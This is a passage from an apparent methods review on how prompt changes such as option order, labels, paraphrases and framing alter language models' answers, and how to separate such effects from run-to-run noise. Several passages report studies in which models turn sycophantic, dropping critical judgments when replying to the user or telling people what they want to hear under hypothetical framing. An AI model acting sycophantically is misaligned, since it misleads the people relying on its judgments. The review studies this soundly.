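Kamal and colleagues applied their seven types of change to models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Three of their datasets have correct answers: MMLU (exam questions), ARC (school science) and CulturalBench-Easy (facts about cultures). Three others cover opinions or values: the Political Compass Test, ValueBench and the World Values Survey. The models ran at temperature zero and had to pick one of the listed options. For each item and type of change, the researchers computed the majority share across the prompt variants, then averaged over items.

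The mean consistency was 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for opinions. The difference depended heavily on the type of change.

| Type of change | Opinion questions | Factual questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option order | 0.328 | 0.485 | 0.157 |
| Layout | 0.743 | 0.873 | 0.130 |
| Option labels | 0.771 | 0.827 | 0.057 |
| Paraphrase | 0.888 | 0.938 | 0.050 |
| Spelling noise | 0.917 | 0.938 | 0.021 |
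| Logically equivalent form | 0.928 | 0.943 | 0.015 |
| Synonyms | 0.933 | 0.938 | 0.005 |

The overall scores are plain averages of the seven rows, so they depend on which rows the researchers included. Leaving out option order would make the scores 0.91 and 0.86 and shrink the gap between them by a quarter. Using only the synonyms row would leave almost no gap.

Some of the remaining gap may come from the answer scales. Opinion questionnaires often offer degrees of agreement, and the majority share counts a move from "agree" to "strongly agree" as a complete change of answer. Factual questions don't have neighbouring answers like these. A score that accounts for the distance between answers, such as Krippendorff's alpha, would show how much of the instability comes from small moves along the scale.

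The pattern also differs between model families. For Gemma, Llama and Mistral, the type of prompt change had a stronger statistical effect on each opinion dataset than on any factual one. For Qwen, the effect was strongest on the science questions and weakest on the Political Compass Test. The paper's summary of effects by dataset doesn't show this exception, because its numbers are identical to those for Gemma alone.

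Kamal and colleagues name only the model families, not the versions or sizes, which makes their results hard to compare with other studies. They also did not measure how often an identical prompt gets a different answer, although at temperature zero such variation probably matters less than the larger differences in the table. Perhaps most importantly, they describe a paraphrase as a rewrite of the instruction, so the paraphrase score of 0.888 is weak evidence of how models respond when the opinion question itself is reworded.

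### Does the order of the options matter as much as it seems?

A consistency of 0.328 would mean that a model's most common answer accounts for only about a third of its answers when the order of the options changes. We can't accept this without knowing whether the researchers compared the letters the models chose or the options those letters stood for.

Suppose a question has four options, and a researcher rotates them so that each option appears once in every position. The table shows the majority share for two imaginary models.

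| Model | Comparing letters | Comparing the chosen options |
|---|---|---|
| Always chooses "agree", wherever it appears | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Always chooses the first option, whatever it is | 1.00 | 0.25 |

If the options are shuffled and answers are compared by letter, a model that keeps the same opinion can be scored as inconsistent, and one that always picks the same letter is scored as consistent. Kamal and colleagues say they converted substituted labels back to the original letters, so that "1" and "A" count as the same answer. For shuffled options, they mention only tracking the correct answer "when one exists", and opinion questions don't have one.

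On the researchers' factual questions, a model's majority share on a question can't be lower than the fraction of its answers that are correct, because its most common answer is at least as frequent as the correct one. If the researchers compared options rather than letters, a score of 0.485 means the models got at most 48.5% of these questions right after shuffling, about the level of a weak model. Hua and colleagues measured accuracies of up to 0.90 for a Gemma model on ARC questions. Letters therefore probably affected the score in at least some cases, and 0.328 probably exaggerates how often opinions change with the order of the options.

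The effect itself is real, however. Kamal and colleagues cite *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024), among other studies, for the finding that survey answers depend on option order and labels. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (Fuentes-Jofre and Candia, 2026) avoids the problem with letters. In its experiment, models played individual citizens of Chile, France and Brazil choosing between two policy proposals. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia swapped the proposals and translated each "A" or "B" back into the proposal it stood for before comparing. At temperature zero, between 12.3% and 31.2% of choices changed. In the French and Brazilian tests, Gemma 4 and Qwen3 tended to choose the proposal in position A, and Ministral 3 the one in position B.

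A model that plays a citizen may have weaker preferences than one that answers for itself, so these percentages may not apply to ordinary opinion questions. They also come from questions with only two options, so they can't be compared directly with a majority share over several orders of a longer list. But they show that order effects persist in Gemma 4, a model family released in 2026.

Averages can hide the effects of answer order. Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026), in *AuAu*, gave questionnaires on authoritarian attitudes to 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. When they reversed the order of the answer options, the average score moved by only 0.03, and the models' rates of authoritarian answers under the two orders correlated at 0.93. But many of these questionnaires contain both authoritarian and anti-authoritarian statements. A model that favours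 the last option will therefore look more authoritarian on some items and less so on others, and the two shifts can cancel out. For this reason, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) measures order sensitivity separately for each item.

Whether a model favours the first or last option listed can depend on how it is asked to answer. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found mostly small order effects, but GPT-5 mini was an exception. Order shifted its answers by up to 23 percentage points towards the last-listed option in yes/no questions, and by up to 16 points towards the first-listed option when it restated its judgment in its own words. A researcher therefore can't measure a model's order preference once and subtract it from every later result.

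### What relabelling did to moral dilemmas

Changing the option labels caused one of the largest reversals. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated an experiment by Takemoto based on the Moral Machine, a survey about self-driving cars whose brakes fail. In each dilemma, the model chooses between two outcomes, "Case 1" and "Case 2", in which different people or animals die. When Oh and Demberg relabeled these "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 7B almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer. Its apparent preferences, such as saving the old rather than the young, almost entirely reversed.

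A model that preferred only a label appeared to have moral preferences because the original procedure distributed the scenarios unevenly between the two cases. In about three quarters of the dilemmas about group size, for example, the same kind of outcome appeared under "Case 1". A model that always chose "Case 1" would therefore appear to have a preference about group size. Oh and Demberg generated new dilemmas that balanced the two positions, and counted how many answers changed with each alteration of the prompt.

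| Change to the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Case 1" and "Case 2" become "(A)" and "(B)" | 53% | 38% | 36% | 20% |
| The two labels trade places | 65% | 10% | 39% | 37% |
| The two scenarios trade places | 52% | 78% | 43% | 19% |
| Double bars separate the sections | 25% | 12% | 28% | 11% |
| "Better for autonomous driving" becomes "better for you" | 14% | 11% | 36% | 14% |

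Swapping the labels changed Mistral's answers in only 10% of cases, but swapping the order of the scenarios changed them in 78%. Its answers evidently depended mostly on which scenario came first. Llama 3.1 70B was more sensitive to the labels.

Oh and Demberg sampled answers at temperature 0.6, so some of these changes are due to chance, but they don't report how often answers change when the same prompt is repeated. The 11% for double bars suggests a rough upper limit on the changes due to chance in Llama 3.1 70B. If so, the 20% for new labels and the 37% for swapped labels include an effect beyond chance. The 14% for "better for you" may not, and that wording arguably changes the question.

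Mazeika and colleagues argued in 2025 that order effects mainly signal indifference rather than error, according to *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026). On this view, a model that chooses "A" in either order has no strong preference, and averaging over both orders correctly gives a result near 50–50. This is reasonable when two options are nearly tied. But one version of the OLMo model chose "Case 2" in 99% of Oh and Demberg's 50,000 dilemmas, and the average is the same whether a model weighed the options and found them equal or ignored them. Averaging also doesn't help a user who asks once and gets a definite answer that depends on the layout.

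### What happens when only the wording changes?

Alhetelah and Ahmad put their 200 questions and the paraphrases to five models at temperature zero and allowed only "Yes", "No" or "Neither". On average, about 91% of DeepSeek Reasoner's answers to the paraphrases matched its most frequent answer to the same item. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 90%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B scored somewhat lower.

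An average score of 90% means that more than one question in ten got at least two different answers. With five paraphrases, one deviating answer lowers a question's score to 80%. The average could therefore be 90% because 100 of the 200 questions got one deviating answer, or because the answers to 50 of them split three to two.

Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.64 and 0.67 for the three most consistent models but only 0.31 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Alhetelah and Ahmad interpret the low values as greater sensitivity to wording. Kappa could also be low because the models gave one answer far more often than the other, as in the earlier example of a model that says "yes" to nearly everything. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B agreed with each other on 92.9% of the prompts, which would be easy to explain if both said "yes" most of the time. The counts of each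 answer would show whether they did.

Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, tested specific grammatical changes rather than loose paraphrases. They started from 239 policy statements, such as that event organizers should be able to request a vaccination certificate. A model wrote most of the new versions, and the researchers checked them all by hand. Four small open models rated their agreement from 1 to 7, with 30 answers per prompt at temperature 0.8. The repeated answers allow a comparison between the effect of grammar and random variation between answers. The table gives the typical difference in points.

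| Change | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original prompt repeated) | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| "request" becomes "make a request for" | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Active becomes passive | 1.11 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| "What organizers should be able to request is …" | 1.20 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| "It is the certificate that organizers …" | 1.23 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.60 |

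One point is the step from "agree" to "slightly agree", so most of these changes would not turn support into opposition. The two constructions that change the emphasis produced the largest differences. "It is the certificate that organizers should be able to request" suggests a contrast with something else that they should not request. People might hesitate over that sentence too, and Huang and colleagues accept that small differences in meaning may remain.

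They also tested negations and opposites, which should make a consistent model reverse its answer. Models failed to do this more often than they changed sides after a harmless rewrite. Among pairs of statements on which a model clearly took a side, the worst flip rate for any change was 27% for the smaller Gemma model and 14% for the larger Qwen model. A model that handles "not" poorly could contradict itself on a pair like "allow" and "forbid" for reasons unrelated to the human reluctance to forbid.

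### Instructions, languages and speakers

Rewording the instruction can affect individual answers very differently from the overall result. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) asked models to vote on thousands of real motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. For the Dutch and Norwegian motions, it also tested five variants of the voting instruction while keeping the text of the motions the same. One variant added detail, one reversed the order of "for" and "against", and three replaced those words with other pairs.

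Small models such as Mistral 7B, Falcon3 7B and Llama 2 7B changed their vote most often, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini rarely did. This is fairly strong evidence that the two GPT models are stable, because a motion counted as changed if any variant altered the vote. One replacement pair, "favorable" and "detrimental", changed the question from whether one would vote for a motion to whether the motion is good. Overall political positions hardly moved, even for models that often changed individual votes.

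Comparisons between models can be similarly robust. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) describes a test of models on 18 dilemmas with no right answer, posed in Korean and English. The language changed the pattern of answers, but Claude Opus was the least committed of Anthropic's models in both languages.

Changing the situation a prompt describes can have large effects even on models whose answers rarely change with rewording. GPT-4o-mini rarely changed its vote when Chen and colleagues reworded the instruction, but it became clearly less supportive when they attributed the same motions to right-wing parties. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave seven models posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models first judged the posts as a third party's account and then replied to them as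 the user's own messages. Depending on the model, 28% to 46% of the critical judgments disappeared from the replies.

Both results come from changes to more than the wording. A party's name gives the model information about a motion, and replying to a person serves a different purpose from judging a stranger. Li and colleagues also asked for an evaluation only in the first case. Including such prompts among the paraphrases would make a model look much more sensitive to wording than it is. However, a study that tested only paraphrases could miss changes that matter more to users.

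### Why do the studies disagree?

Moore and colleagues found large models fairly consistent, while Oh and Demberg concluded that trivial prompt changes overturn moral judgments. The two studies used different models, topics, prompt changes and scoring methods, so comparing their main results can't show which difference matters. Comparisons within each study are more informative.

The type of change matters. Oh and Demberg found that, on the same dilemmas, swapping the labels changed 37% of Llama 3.1 70B's answers, while separating the sections with double bars changed only 11%. Paraphrases tend to have modest effects, even in quite different studies. Kamal and colleagues' score of 0.888 for reworded instructions is close to the roughly 0.90 that Alhetelah and Ahmad found for reworded questions, although the two studies used different models and answer formats. Much of the apparent conflict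 over whether models have stable opinions therefore arises because some studies test wording and others test how the options appear.

How much a prompt change moves the answers also depends on the model. Changing the labels to "(A)" and "(B)" altered 53% of answers from Llama 2 7B but 20% from Llama 3.1 70B. Moore and colleagues found an order bias in most of their smaller models but not in the larger ones. Size does not fully explain these differences, since Llama 3.1 is also newer and Llama 3 70B was among the less consistent models in Alhetelah and Ahmad's test.

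A model's certainty may partly explain how often rewording changes its answer. Suppose a rewording lowers the score of "yes" by 0.5 relative to "no". At temperature 1, a model that gave "yes" a probability of 0.55 now gives it 0.43, so its most probable answer changes. A model that started at 0.99 still gives "yes" more than 0.98. Chen and colleagues found that the GPT models' probabilities were mostly close to 1 and those of several small models were much less extreme, which fits the difference in how often their votes changed. But a low flip rate can also come from evasive answers. The larger models that Huang and colleagues tested had lower flip rates than the smaller ones partly because they moved towards the neutral middle of the scale and took a clear side less often.

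The evidence on topics is also reasonably good, because Moore and colleagues tested the same models on different topics. Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent across related questions on uncontroversial topics as on controversial ones, while for GPT-4o the difference was only about 17%. Both Llama 3 and the human participants gave highly consistent answers about women's rights and very inconsistent ones about euthanasia. Some of this inconsistency may reflect reasonable distinctions between related questions, but the models were also less consistent across paraphrases on controversial topics. Oh and Demberg similarly found that models remained accurate across prompt variants when a scenario contained no real dilemma.

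Most of these comparisons use models released between 2023 and 2025. Gemma 4, a newer model, was still sensitive to the order of the options, but none of the experiments tested the companies' largest models of late 2026. GPT-4o-mini answered consistently when its instructions were reworded, which is a reason to expect that those larger models will do the same. It is a weaker reason to expect consistency when the options are reordered, because option order strongly affected GPT-5 mini's answers.

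## How can the effect of wording be told from chance variation?

If a model answers "yes" to one wording of the euthanasia question and "no" to another, that single pair doesn't show that the wording changed the answer, because the model's answers can also vary between runs of the same prompt. Suppose the model says "yes" 70% of the time under either wording and "no" otherwise. The chance of a "yes" followed by a "no" is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the chance of the reverse is also 0.21, so two runs of an identical prompt give different answers 42% of the time.

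Adding more items doesn't solve the problem. With 100 items of this kind, the flip rate between the two wordings would be about 42%, which looks like extreme sensitivity to wording even though the wording has no effect.

### Repeating the same prompt

The simplest way is to run the same prompt several times and measure how often the answers differ, which gives the noise floor. A flip rate between two wordings is evidence of a wording effect only if it is higher than the floor, and the two wordings can have different floors. The table shows what happens when wording A gets a "yes" 70% of the time and wording B gets a "yes" more or less often than that.

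| "Yes" under B | Two runs of A differ | Two runs of B differ | A run of A and a run of B differ | Excess over the average floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.25 |

In the third row, the wording has a real effect, yet the flip rate is lower than the floor for wording A, so someone who repeated only wording A would miss the effect. Subtracting the average of the two floors from the flip rate solves this. If p and q are the probabilities of "yes" under the two wordings, the excess is exactly (p − q)². A shift of ten percentage points therefore adds only one percentage point to the flip rate, which is very hard to detect. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) uses a similar correction to study how answers change when a model's document collection grows, and recommends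 reporting the uncorrected agreement next to the corrected figure.

The floor also depends on the question. *Instability Floors* (2026) tested AI agents that make clinical decisions. Young and Matthews (2026) report in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* that one of these agents changed its decision in 8.7% of pairs of identical prompts. The rate was 2.2% for decisions about moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for decisions about caution with controlled drugs. A flip rate of 10% would be well above the floor for the first type of decision and below it for the second. None of the earlier audits that *Instability Floors* lists reported a floor for each type of decision alongside its flip rates.

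Measuring how often answers change when the same prompt is repeated can change the conclusion about wording. Reordering answer options often changes a model's answers, but *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) found that it changed a closed model's answers to multiple-choice questions about as often as repeating the same order did. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) compared eight versions of the instructions for a GPT-4.1 judge that picks the better of two responses. Only 162 of 496 prompts got the same outcome under all eight versions. Seven reruns of the original instructions would also have changed some outcomes, so the study compares the changes under each version with how often the judge disagrees with itself when the instructions stay the same.

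A five-day project in a 2026 AI safety training course shows how hard it is to get a clear result from few runs. Participants tested whether rewording changes the outcome of alignment evaluations (tests for undesirable behaviour). They ran 14 models on three evaluations covering honesty, attempts to persuade the user, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each evaluation had only two or three base prompts. They ran each base prompt 20 times and each of its 26 variations four times.

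In the sycophancy evaluation, almost all models' scores varied more when the prompt was reworded than when the original was repeated. In the other two evaluations, this was true of most models, but the difference was less clear. Framing a request as hypothetical consistently increased sycophancy, especially in weaker models. The effects of other variations were mostly inconsistent across models and evaluations, and more capable models were not generally more stable.

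Four runs per variation are too few to measure the effect of a single variation on a single model. If a model is honest in half of its answers to a prompt, the rate measured from four runs will be off by 19 percentage points on average, and the rate from 20 runs by 9. With four runs, a variation would have to change the honesty rate by about 50 points to stand out clearly from chance. A comparison with the noise floor also needs the same number of runs on both sides, because otherwise the condition with fewer runs will seem to have changed more. The result for hypothetical framing is more credible because it recurred across models, but it was one of many combinations the participants examined, and a few of those would stand out by chance. Putting a request in hypothetical terms also arguably changes its meaning.

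Another approach is to reduce the noise. Young and Matthews asked models to assess pain in patients who differed only in race and sex, and compared answers generated with the same random seed, the number that determines the software's random draws. Suppose the software picks "yes" whenever a random number between 0 and 1 is below the model's probability of "yes". With a shared seed, two wordings with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 get different answers only when the number falls between 0.6 and 0.7, which happens in 10% of pairs. With independent draws, the answers would differ in 46% of pairs. Identical prompts with a shared seed always get the same answer. This method works best for one-word answers, because in a longer text the first different word affects everything that follows. It also requires control over the seed, which some companies don't offer.

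A comparison of two wordings must also use the same items for both. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, had five models rate job applications under names that suggest different races. When they reworded the instructions, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower than white ones. But in that part of the experiment, the Black and white names were on different applications, and those with Black names were weaker to begin with. When both groups of names were on the same applications, the effect of the rewording was only 0.01 points.

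### Comparing whole sets of answers

A researcher who has run each wording several times can use a permutation test to check whether the difference between them is larger than chance would likely produce. Suppose a model answers "yes" in nine of ten runs under wording A and in five of ten under wording B. If the wording has no effect, it is arbitrary which ten of the 20 answers are labeled "A". The researcher can reshuffle the labels many times and count how often the gap is at least as large as the real one. In this example, the fraction of such reshuffles, called the p-value, is 14%. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below 5%, so this gap is compatible with chance.

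For free text, there are no "yes" answers to count. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, solve this by working with similarities between answers:

1. Collect the same number of answers to the original and the changed prompt.
2. Use embeddings to compute the similarity of every pair of answers to the original prompt. Then do the same for every pair that consists of one answer to each prompt.
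3. Measure how far apart these two sets of similarities are, for example with the Jensen–Shannon divergence.
4. Reshuffle the answers between the two prompts, repeat steps 2 and 3 each time, and count how often the distance is at least as large as the real one.

Reshuffling the answers rather than the similarity scores is important because the scores are not independent. Each answer appears in many pairs, so one odd answer lowers many scores at once.

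The method can miss a large change in a model's answers, which matters for questions of opinion. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question about euthanasia half of the time under the original wording and always under the new one. Two answers to the original wording agree half of the time, and so do an answer to the original and an answer to the new wording. The two sets of similarities look alike, so the test finds little or no effect. Running the test again with the wordings swapped would reveal the change, because answers to the new wording always agree with each other but agree with answers to the original only half of the time.

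Rauba and colleagues tried the test on a medical question, adding role instructions such as "Act as a doctor" or "Act as a comedian". They expected the four medical roles to make no difference and the other four to change the answers. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, none of the medical roles had a significant effect, while five of the eight results for the other roles were significant. Smaller models did not show this pattern. Gemma-2-9B's answers, for example, changed significantly for three of the medical roles and none of the others.

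These results depend on the embedding model. When Rauba and colleagues tried three other models, all four medical roles had significant effects under each one. The comedian and the child still had the largest effects, so the ranking of the roles is more reliable than the significance result for any single role. A nonsignificant result means only that the test detected no change under the chosen similarity measure.

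With enough runs, almost any change to a prompt will have a statistically significant effect. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked a Llama 3 model whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great. The model said "yes" 87.0% of the time when the prompt had "RA Fisher" and 94.8% of the time when a nearly identical prompt had "R.A. Fisher", a real difference but one few people would care about. They ran each version 168,700 times, though about 200 runs of each would usually be enough to detect a difference of this size.

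Acharyya and colleagues therefore collect a set of wordings that the researcher regards as equivalent and test whether the answers to a new wording fall outside the set's range, rather than whether they exactly match the answers to the original. If the equivalent wordings of the euthanasia question get a "yes" between 62% and 78% of the time, a new wording that gets 75% is unremarkable, but one that gets 30% needs an explanation.

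### Paraphrases as a placebo

In drug trials, doctors give some patients a placebo because people may improve after taking any pill. Researchers need a similar control to attribute the effect of a prompt change to one feature. Replacing "he" with "she" in a medical question changes the patient's gender, but a model may respond to any change in the text.

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) compares the effect of swapping a patient's gender with the effect of paraphrasing, using 919 exam questions from the MedQA dataset chosen so that gender had no bearing on the diagnosis. Swapping the gender changed 14.9% of the answers of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, while paraphrasing part of the question without changing the gender changed 14.1%. The difference of about seven questions was not statistically significant, but without the paraphrases for comparison, the 14.9%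 could easily have been mistaken for evidence of gender bias.

A larger, 70-billion-parameter model changed fewer answers, 7.4% after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase. The difference between these two rates was significant (p = 0.038), so the claim that gender swaps change no more answers than paraphrases holds only for the smaller model. But the gender swap changed only 1.4 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase, a much smaller effect than the raw 7.4%.

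The placebo has to be about as large as the change under study. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of tokens paraphrased from 5% to 60%, the flip rate on one question rose from 6% to 14%. For each item, they therefore had GPT-5.2 write a paraphrase that changed about the same fraction of tokens as the targeted change. If a gender swap altered one word, the paraphrase also altered one word, for example by turning a "somewhat intense" ache into a "fairly intense" one.

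Yang and colleagues then re-examined MedPerturb, a dataset on which models had seemed to respond to a patient's gender and writing style. Two Llama 3.1 models answered three yes/no questions about each of 100 cases, such as whether the patient could manage the problem at home. The researchers tested four changes to the text: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding expressions of uncertainty, and adding colourful language. With five ways of scoring the difference, this made 120 tests, so they used a stricter significance threshold to limit false alarms.

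Only five of the 120 tests were significant, all for colourful language and the smaller model. These five effects may be slightly exaggerated, since the paraphrases often changed fewer tokens than the colourful rewrites. The other 115 results don't prove that gender and style have no effect, because tests on only 100 cases could have missed moderate effects, and the 120 tests are really 24 comparisons, each scored in five ways.

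Yang and colleagues also tested the same 24 comparisons against a noise floor, with ten runs per prompt. Fourteen exceeded it, but twelve of those did not exceed the paraphrase baseline. A change can therefore have a clear effect on the answers, but no more than an ordinary rewording would. The choice of baseline does not explain the whole gap, however, because the two tests used different scores and the paraphrase test was also more demanding in other ways.

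To check that their test could detect an obvious effect, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked the models whether the patient was male. The answer changed in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one, far more often than after a paraphrase.

The right baseline depends on the claim. A researcher who wants to know whether rewording matters at all can't use rewording as the baseline.

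| Claim about the euthanasia item | What to compare the change with |
|---|---|
| This rewording changes the model's answers | Repeated runs of each wording |
| This rewording changes them more than others do | A set of other equivalent rewordings |
| Naming a political party in the question changes them because of the party | Paraphrases that change about as much text but name no party |

Paraphrases are an imperfect control because some of them change the meaning of the text. This makes the answers vary more, so a targeted change must have a larger effect to stand out from that variation. A researcher who uses careless paraphrases could dismiss a real effect as ordinary sensitivity to wording.

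### Shifts that don't flip the answer

A flip rate based on the most probable answer misses any shift that leaves the same answer most probable, and sampling one answer per wording is only slightly more sensitive. If a change in wording lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85, the sampled flip rate is 18.5%, barely above the average noise floor of 17.5%. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures such a shift directly.

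Yang and colleagues compute this divergence twice for each item, once between the original and the targeted change and once between the original and the paraphrase. They subtract the paraphrase divergence from the targeted-change divergence and test whether the average difference is above zero. Because both divergences come from the same item, differences in how certain the model is from item to item matter less.

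In some conditions in their simulations, this approach detected moderate effects almost every time, while the flip rate detected them barely more often than its false alarm rate of about 5%. Part of this advantage comes from the data rather than the formula, because the simulated divergences used exact probabilities, while the flip rates used randomly drawn answers, which added run-to-run variation. A researcher who has to estimate the probabilities from a few runs loses much of this advantage.

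The approach did find a real gender effect in a set of short biographies. Yang and colleagues asked two Qwen3 models whether each person was a professor or a nurse, then swapped the gender in the text. For the larger model, the swap changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did. But changing the person from male to female consistently shifted the answers away from "professor", lowering its log-odds by about 0.5. The log-odds here are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "professor" to that of "nurse".

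As with rewordings, a shift of this size changes the answer only if the model is nearly undecided. For most biographies the model was far from undecided, with log-odds typically about 15 from the middle, so few answers changed. With a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the smaller Qwen3 model's excess flip rate was no longer significant (p = 0.093), but the divergence was still highly significant.

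Divergence has its own weakness because it does not measure direction. A change that always makes "yes" more likely can have the same average divergence as a paraphrase that makes it more likely for some items and less likely for others, but only the first is a bias. This matters for another result from Yang and colleagues, who gave Llama models yes/no decisions about people of different races, ages and genders. For the larger model, describing a person as Black rather than white raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.0 on average, enough to turn 50% into 73%. None of the 14 demographic changes moved the answers significantly further than paraphrases did, but the tests did not measure direction, so they don't show that the shifts were as random as those from paraphrases. For the biographies, Yang and colleagues tested direction separately, and this gave the clearest evidence of bias.

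### How many independent observations are there?

A researcher who runs 20 wordings of the euthanasia question 50 times each has 1,000 answers but only one item. If the model has an unusual view on euthanasia, all 1,000 answers reflect it. They provide a lot of evidence about how the model answers this question but almost none about how it answers other moral questions.

Treating such answers as independent makes a result look more precise than it is. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, cites a standard correction from survey statistics, the design effect:

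DEFF = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of answers per item and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same item. With 100 items, ten answers to each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. The 1,000 answers carry about as much information as 180 independent ones, and the margin of error is more than twice what it would be if all 1,000 were independent. The usual solution is to average the answers to each item first and calculate the margin of error from these averages. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) likewise treats a question, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as a single unit. In one of its test sets, 195 prompts formed 75 units.

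Dependence can also arise between simulated people. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, examined generative surveys, in which a language model plays many people to predict how the public will react to a product or message. Their simulated shoppers read a customer's statement about wanting to buy sneakers or boots and said whether they would be interested in the product too. Each statement came in many wordings, such as "I'm looking to purchase some new trainers".

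To check for false alarms, Helm and Priebe divided 50 wordings of the sneaker statement into two groups and tested whether the shoppers preferred one group to the other. Since both groups described the same product, a valid test at the 5% level should find a preference about 5% of the time. They first used the sign test, which counts how many shoppers favor each group and compares the split with what coin tosses would produce. With 50 shoppers, ten wordings and five runs of each, it found a preference in 53% to 71% of trials for eight of the ten models.

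The sign test fails because the shoppers all read the same wordings. If one group of wordings happens to contain more appealing sentences, most shoppers will lean towards it, and adding more shoppers will only make the false result look more certain. A split of 35 to 15 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if 50 people decided independently, but here a few sentences may have affected everybody in the same way.

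Helm and Priebe propose a permutation test that uses wordings rather than shoppers as its units. It pairs each wording of one message with a wording of the other and, for each pair, averages the difference in "yes" answers over all shoppers. The test statistic is the average of these differences across pairs. If neither message is more appealing, each pair's difference could just as well have had the opposite sign, so the test flips the signs at random many times and counts how often the resulting average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. In the sneaker experiment, this reduced the false alarm rate to between 2% and 8% for the nine models that did not always answer "yes".

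The same reasoning applies when a researcher compares two policies, or two ways of framing the euthanasia question, using several wordings of each. The number of wordings then limits how low the p-value can be, however many answers the researcher collects. Five pairs of wordings allow 2⁵ = 32 patterns of signs. Even if all five differences have the same sign, the pattern with every sign reversed is equally extreme, so the exact p-value can't be lower than 2/32, or about 0.06. Reaching the usual 5% threshold requires at least six pairs.

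## How many prompts, models and repeated runs are enough?

A researcher who can afford 60 calls per item could run one prompt 60 times or run 20 prompt variants once on each of three models. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for psychological tests and human raters, lets the researcher compare such plans before paying for the calls.

### Splitting the variance

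The researcher first decides what they want the scores to distinguish, which is called the object of measurement. In an opinion survey, this might be the items, if the aim is to learn which policies get more support. The researcher then decides which conditions are interchangeable, meaning any of them would be equally acceptable. Each kind of condition, such as wording, model or run, is called a facet.

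Suppose every item goes to every model under every prompt variant, with several runs of each combination. Items, variants and models are then "crossed", while runs are "nested" inside each combination, because the third run under one wording has no special connection to the third run under another. If the answers are numbers, such as ratings from 0 to 5, each one is a sum:

X_ivmr = μ + a_i + b_v + c_m + (ab)_iv + (ac)_im + (bc)_vm + (abc)_ivm + e_ivmr

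Here μ is the overall average, and a_i is how far item i lies above or below it. Similarly, b_v and c_m are the deviations for prompt variant v and model m. The terms in brackets are interactions. For example, (ac)_im is large if model m rates item i much higher than expected from the item and model effects alone. The last term is the difference between runs, plus anything unexplained. Under the theory's assumption that the terms are independent, the total variance is the sum of eight components, which standard software can estimate.

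A later study might average its answers over n_v variants, n_m models and n_r runs of each combination. This shrinks each source of error by the number of times the study samples it:

σ²_rel = σ²_iv/n_v + σ²_im/n_m + σ²_ivm/(n_v n_m) + σ²_e/(n_v n_m n_r)

σ²_abs = σ²_rel + σ²_v/n_v + σ²_m/n_m + σ²_vm/(n_v n_m)

Two coefficients compare the variance between items with these errors:

G = σ²_i / (σ²_i + σ²_rel)

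Φ = σ²_i / (σ²_i + σ²_abs)

The generalizability coefficient G is suited to rankings. If a model rates every policy half a point too high, the ranking stays the same, so G doesn't include this shift as error. The dependability coefficient Φ does include it, so Φ is the right coefficient for statements about levels, such as "average support is 3.5 out of 5".

### An example with simulated data

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial for linguists, works through a simulated example in which three language models rate 120 items, each a written request to a professor for more time. Each model rates each request five times under each of four wordings of the instructions, for a total of 7,200 ratings. Kishore chose the variances and had a program draw the scores, so the numbers illustrate the method but are not evidence of how real models behave.

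| Component | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 1.089 | 67.5% |
| Wordings | 0.053 | 3.3% |
| Models | 0.077 | 4.8% |
| Item × wording | 0.052 | 3.2% |
| Item × model | 0.154 | 9.5% |
| Wording × model | 0.009 | 0.5% |
| Item × wording × model | 0.072 | 4.5% |
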